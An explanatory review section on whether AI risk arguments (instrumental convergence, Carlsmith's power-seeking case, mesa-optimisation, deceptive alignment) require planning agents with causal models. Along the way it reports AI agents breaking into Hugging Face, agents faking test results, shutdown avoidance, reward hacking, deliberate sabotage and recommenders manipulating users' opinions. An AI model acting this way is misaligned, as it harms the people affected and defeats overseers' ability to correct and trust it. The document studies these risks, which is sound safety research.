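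Much of the evidence about what the agents foresaw comes from their written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how they decided. Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. In the grid experiment, the decoder predicted the first step better than chance before GPT-OSS-20B had written any reasoning. A model may also write a consideration that has no effect on its choice. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

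People and programs that interpret the reasoning can introduce further errors. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked, though the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

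Written reasoning can still help people predict what an agent will do. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring can work even if the reasoning does not cause the action. To show that the reasoning helped to cause the action, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning and see whether the agent then acted differently.

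## What threat models built on planning agents assume

Several well-known arguments about dangerous AI include a step in which a system foresees the consequences of its actions. In some of them, training that rewarded those actions could replace the foresight. The others depend on foresight, so they don't apply to a system without a causal model.

### Useful goals and pursued goals

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone counteracted this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as survival, because these help with so many final goals.

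Suppose a machine always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts fewer paperclips after a shutdown, it will avoid the shutdown. A machine that made paperclips by reflex would also make fewer after a shutdown, but this could not affect its behaviour, because it predicts nothing.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue them. An observer can establish that something is useful from their own causal model. To conclude that a system will pursue it, the observer also needs a reason why usefulness would affect what the system does, such as the system's foresight or a history of rewards for the same behaviour.

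Thorstad's main objection is that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare, so the usefulness of money is no reason to expect a bank robbery. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, a robot can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can stay in either of two places. Someone assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states at random, and the robot tries to maximize its long-run average reward. The best state is in the room in two thirds of the possible arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is usually optimal. Turner and colleagues prove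 more generally that keeping more options open is optimal under most rearrangements of the rewards.

The theorem applies to optimal policies, whatever process produced them. It would cover a robot that learned to avoid shutdown by trial and error as well as it would a planner. But a robot can learn this by trial and error only if shutdowns happen during training and reduce its reward, whereas a planner could avoid the first shutdown it faced.

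Thorstad tests the argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave. With ten such states, the best state would be in Dreamland in 10 of every 12 arrangements, so by the same argument most robots should go there. A sophisticated robot might not go, because it would see that the dream states are all much alike, but then the number of states is also a poor guide to how a robot would treat shutdown. Thorstad adds that a robot acts on its actual values, so the other arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them.

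*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a narrower claim that doesn't depend on counting states. If a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely. The paper concedes that this gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't show how strong the incentive is, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but concludes that it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, though it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

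### Planning and strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) explicitly assumes that the AI systems it considers make plans. In outline, it argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful planning systems and will have strong incentives to do so. It also argues that systems with the wrong objectives will be much easier to build than safe ones, and that some will seek power over humans. This will eventually disempower all of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

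Carlsmith's argument depends on foresight at the step where systems seek power, so he considers only systems with two properties besides advanced abilities. The first is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. The second is strategic awareness, which means that this model includes the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A system with strategic awareness could predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a human could, and would use the prediction in its plans. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

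Carlsmith explains why planning matters by comparing a system that does not seek power to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Such a system can cause great harm, but it won't try to keep its power when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain it before the harm became existential.

Carlsmith only requires a system to be close enough to a planner that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. The system doesn't need to contain a model and a planner as recognisable parts. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets this standard, but a thermostat doesn't. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, a program that follows complex strategies in the video game StarCraft, meets it.

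By this standard, a system without an internal planner could be dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes if it kept behaving like a planner when it mattered. But the most important case is a real opportunity to take power, which a system is unlikely to have met in training, so its learned routines may not work there. Carlsmith considers restating the argument in terms of how training generalises, without mentioning agency, but thinks the argument is strongest if something like planning develops.

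### Optimisers that nobody designed

Training might also produce a planner that nobody intended to build. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

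A training process is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one the engineers used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes with blue doors, the agent may skilfully navigate to other red objects instead.

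An agent could mistakenly pursue red objects without searching for anything, by steering towards red as a reflex. Search makes the mistake more dangerous, because a mesa-optimiser could find ways of reaching red objects that training never rewarded. To do this, it must predict where its plans lead. Some searches don't need such predictions. For example, a program that looks for rhymes can score each word without predicting the word's effect on anyone.

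Hubinger and colleagues assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. Later evidence supports their suggestion that training can produce internal planning. The Sokoban network, for example, formed and revised plans even though its engineers had not built in a planner.

### What a recommender gains by changing its users

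Everitt and colleagues work out which variables an optimal policy would gain from influencing. Their graph of a content recommender has five nodes: the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, the posts it shows, the user's opinions after reading them, and clicks. The posts are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions.

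A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable makes a difference to the expected utility under every optimal policy. A graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions don't, because the recommender can't change them, even though it would gain from doing so. Heated posts might also make users lose sleep, but if sleep has no effect on clicks, the recommender has no incentive to disturb it, though it may still do so as a side effect.

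Suppose the probability of a click depends on the posts and the user as follows.

| | Moderate user | Partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Heated posts | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mild posts | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At first, 10% of users are partisan. Mild posts leave this share unchanged, and heated posts raise it to 50%. The overall probabilities of a click are

heated posts: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

mild posts: 0.30

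so the optimal policy is to show heated posts. To find out how much of this comes from changing opinions, we keep the heated posts but give the users the opinions they would have had after mild ones:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The recommender therefore gains 0.16 by changing opinions. If it couldn't change them, mild posts would be the better choice.

The analyst supplies the causal knowledge in this calculation. A recommender with no information about opinions could still learn to show heated posts by trying both heated and mild ones and keeping a score for each. The scores would approach 0.40 for heated posts and 0.30 for mild posts, as long as the reward included clicks made after opinions had changed. If engineers rewarded only clicks on each user's first visit, the scores would be 0.24 for heated posts and 0.30 for mild posts, and the recommender would settle on mild posts.

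A recommender with the full causal model and the goal of maximising clicks could choose heated posts before it had ever tried them. It could also look for new ways to make users partisan. If someone told it that partisan users were about to leave for another site, it could switch to mild posts at once, while the trial-and-error learner would keep showing heated posts until clicks fell.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, but this works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the predictor were trained on posts offered individually, as they suggest, it would give heated posts a score of 0.24. Training it instead on data from people who had already read weeks of heated posts would raise the score to 0.40, and the recommender would learn to show heated posts.

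The graph alone doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing it requires knowing the causal relations. Everitt and colleagues argue that these relations are often easier to know for a designed system, because many of them follow from the design.

### Which harms require foresight?

The table sorts four kinds of harm by whether the system must have a causal model.

| Harm | Does the system need a causal model? |
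|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw met in training | No, because reward can reinforce the exploit after an accidental discovery |
| Pursuing a wrong goal after a shift | Not to have the wrong goal, but staying competent under many kinds of shift requires one |
| Behaving well in training for strategic reasons | Yes, and it must cover how training changes the system |
| Carrying out a new long plan | Yes, unless the system copies the plan or can get there by trial and error |

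Thorstad describes an agent whose engineers rewarded it for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of such exploits in many systems. Since the reward causes the behaviour, engineers can often stop it by correcting the reward, whether or not the system understands what it is doing.

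The same review found growing evidence that systems pursue wrong goals after a shift, as the CoinRun agent did. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation elsewhere. He thinks language models are much less prone to such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave moral reasons. He also writes that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests they open would be a mistake. But a model's actions may not match its answers. In the grid experiment, for example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key.

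Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a system that pursues the training objective only as a means to another goal. Such a system has to represent how its answers lead to changes in itself. Trial and error is unlikely to teach this strategy directly, because the reward depends on the system's answers and not on whether its goal survives. However, a simpler system could look similar, because if supervisors punish only the bad behaviour they see, it may learn to behave well whenever there are signs of supervision. To tell the two apart, a test that varies what the system is told about future training would have to keep those signs the same.

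For new long plans, the review found no clear case of full intentional power-seeking, and *Institutional AI* suggests that systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That was before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which the agents foresaw some consequences and discovered others by trying things. A harmful campaign therefore doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Trial and error is less useful, though, when the first failed attempt would alert people who could stop the system.

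### Does competence bring foresight with it?

One view is that the planning assumption will come true because companies are training systems to be generally competent. Levine reports that the length of software tasks at which AI succeeds about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. The world-model theorems support this view because they imply that an observer can recover a model from the policy of any system with low enough regret across enough goals or changes.

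The theorems fall short of what Carlsmith's argument needs in two ways. They don't show that the system plans with its model, and the model need only cover what the system's tasks depend on. A system could be excellent at software work without any information about what its operators would do if it resisted shutdown. But an agent that runs long projects among people has reasons to predict what they will do, so its tasks may come to require much of this knowledge. Even a system with strategic awareness would not necessarily have a goal that makes seizing power worthwhile.

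The opposing view is that capable systems will fail erratically. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that many fears about AI depend on the assumption that a superintelligent system would be "supercoherent", consistently pursuing one goal. He called people a "hot mess" because they are intelligent but often inconsistent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

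error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ. Suppose one model overestimates a length by 3 cm on average with a standard deviation of 1 cm, while another overestimates it by 1 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Both have a mean squared error of 10 cm². Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0.1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second.

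They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the rise was not only due to harder questions taking longer.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action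 and try again.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online post, objects that error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not its size. By this measure, the post argues, a model with almost no errors could have an incoherence score close to 1, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also notes that larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

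The measure is also weak evidence about planning, because differences between runs don't show whether a model foresaw the consequences within a run. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one run in a hundred and does the other 99 perfectly. If sabotage counts as 1 and success as 0, the bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The error-incoherence is then 0.99, even if the model planned every act of sabotage carefully.

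The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful mismatch between those targets and what engineers had trained the models to do. They expect that if engineers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve. Their results therefore give little reason to expect a model trained on a flawed objective to pursue it erratically.

Studies of agents on longer tasks also find erratic failures. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 11 model families and found that random variation gradually led capable agents away from the strategies that usually work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models usually made a profit in Vending-Bench, where they run a simulated vending-machine business, but that every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. However, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that the most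 accurate of four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most consistent.

Erratic errors make long plans less likely to succeed. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, the whole plan succeeds only 37% of the time. This protection shrinks as systems get better at detecting and correcting their mistakes, and companies need this ability in agents that do useful long tasks.

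### Recovering the model and building predictors

If a system plans with a world model, knowing that model could help people predict what the system will do. The theorems provide methods for recovering a world model from behaviour, but Levine notes that the method for changed surroundings needs unlimited exact information about the policy. No one yet knows how many ordinary observations would be enough. The recovered model may also use different concepts from the system's own.

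A more serious problem is that these methods require the system to do well on the tests. If a deceptive system deliberately chose badly, the observer could recover a false model. The observer must also know in advance which goal the system is pursuing in the tests.

Another proposal is to build systems that predict without acting. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system could have an excellent causal model without being the agentic planner that Carlsmith's argument assumes. Carlsmith does not count a system as an agentic planner if it only writes out a plan on request, without using the plan to advance an objective of its own.

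A predictor's answers can still affect the world. Suppose engineers reward a system for accurate forecasts of bank failures, and depositors read the forecasts. A forecast of failure may start a run that makes the bank fail. By the path criterion, the system has an incentive to influence depositors, and training could reinforce such forecasts even if the system had no model of their effects. Engineers could remove this path by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. But a user could still build a planner by connecting the predictor to a program that queries it about many possible actions and carries out the best one.

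### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

People who can't inspect a system's model may try to predict its actions from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions. These limits apply even if the system chooses optimally according to its model and its beliefs about its decisions are correct in the training environment.

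In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had naturally. At that level, A cured half the patients and B cured all of them. The data don't show how the other 60% would have responded if a drug had changed their blood pressure. Depending on what the AI believes about them, it may expect cure rates within these ranges:

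treatment A: from 0.2 to 0.8

treatment B: from 0.4 to 1.0

The ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the earlier data. With the second drug, the cure rates are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B in one model, and 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B in the other. If more than two thirds of the earlier patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same cure rates, the ranges would no longer overlap and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

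The uncertainty is greater if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one people measure. In the original example, the AI's expected advantage for B over A could be as low as −0.4, but the guaranteed lower limit falls to −0.64 if a good measured result counts as good by the AI's own standard only 90% of the time. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

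These limits apply to systems guided by a world model. A system that prescribed B by habit and ignored the second drug would be easier to predict, but it would keep prescribing B even if that drug made B dangerous.

Observing a planning system in several environments, or knowing something about the causal structure it believes in, narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new environment. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and nobody specifies how, its behaviour in the original environment can't rule out any decision.
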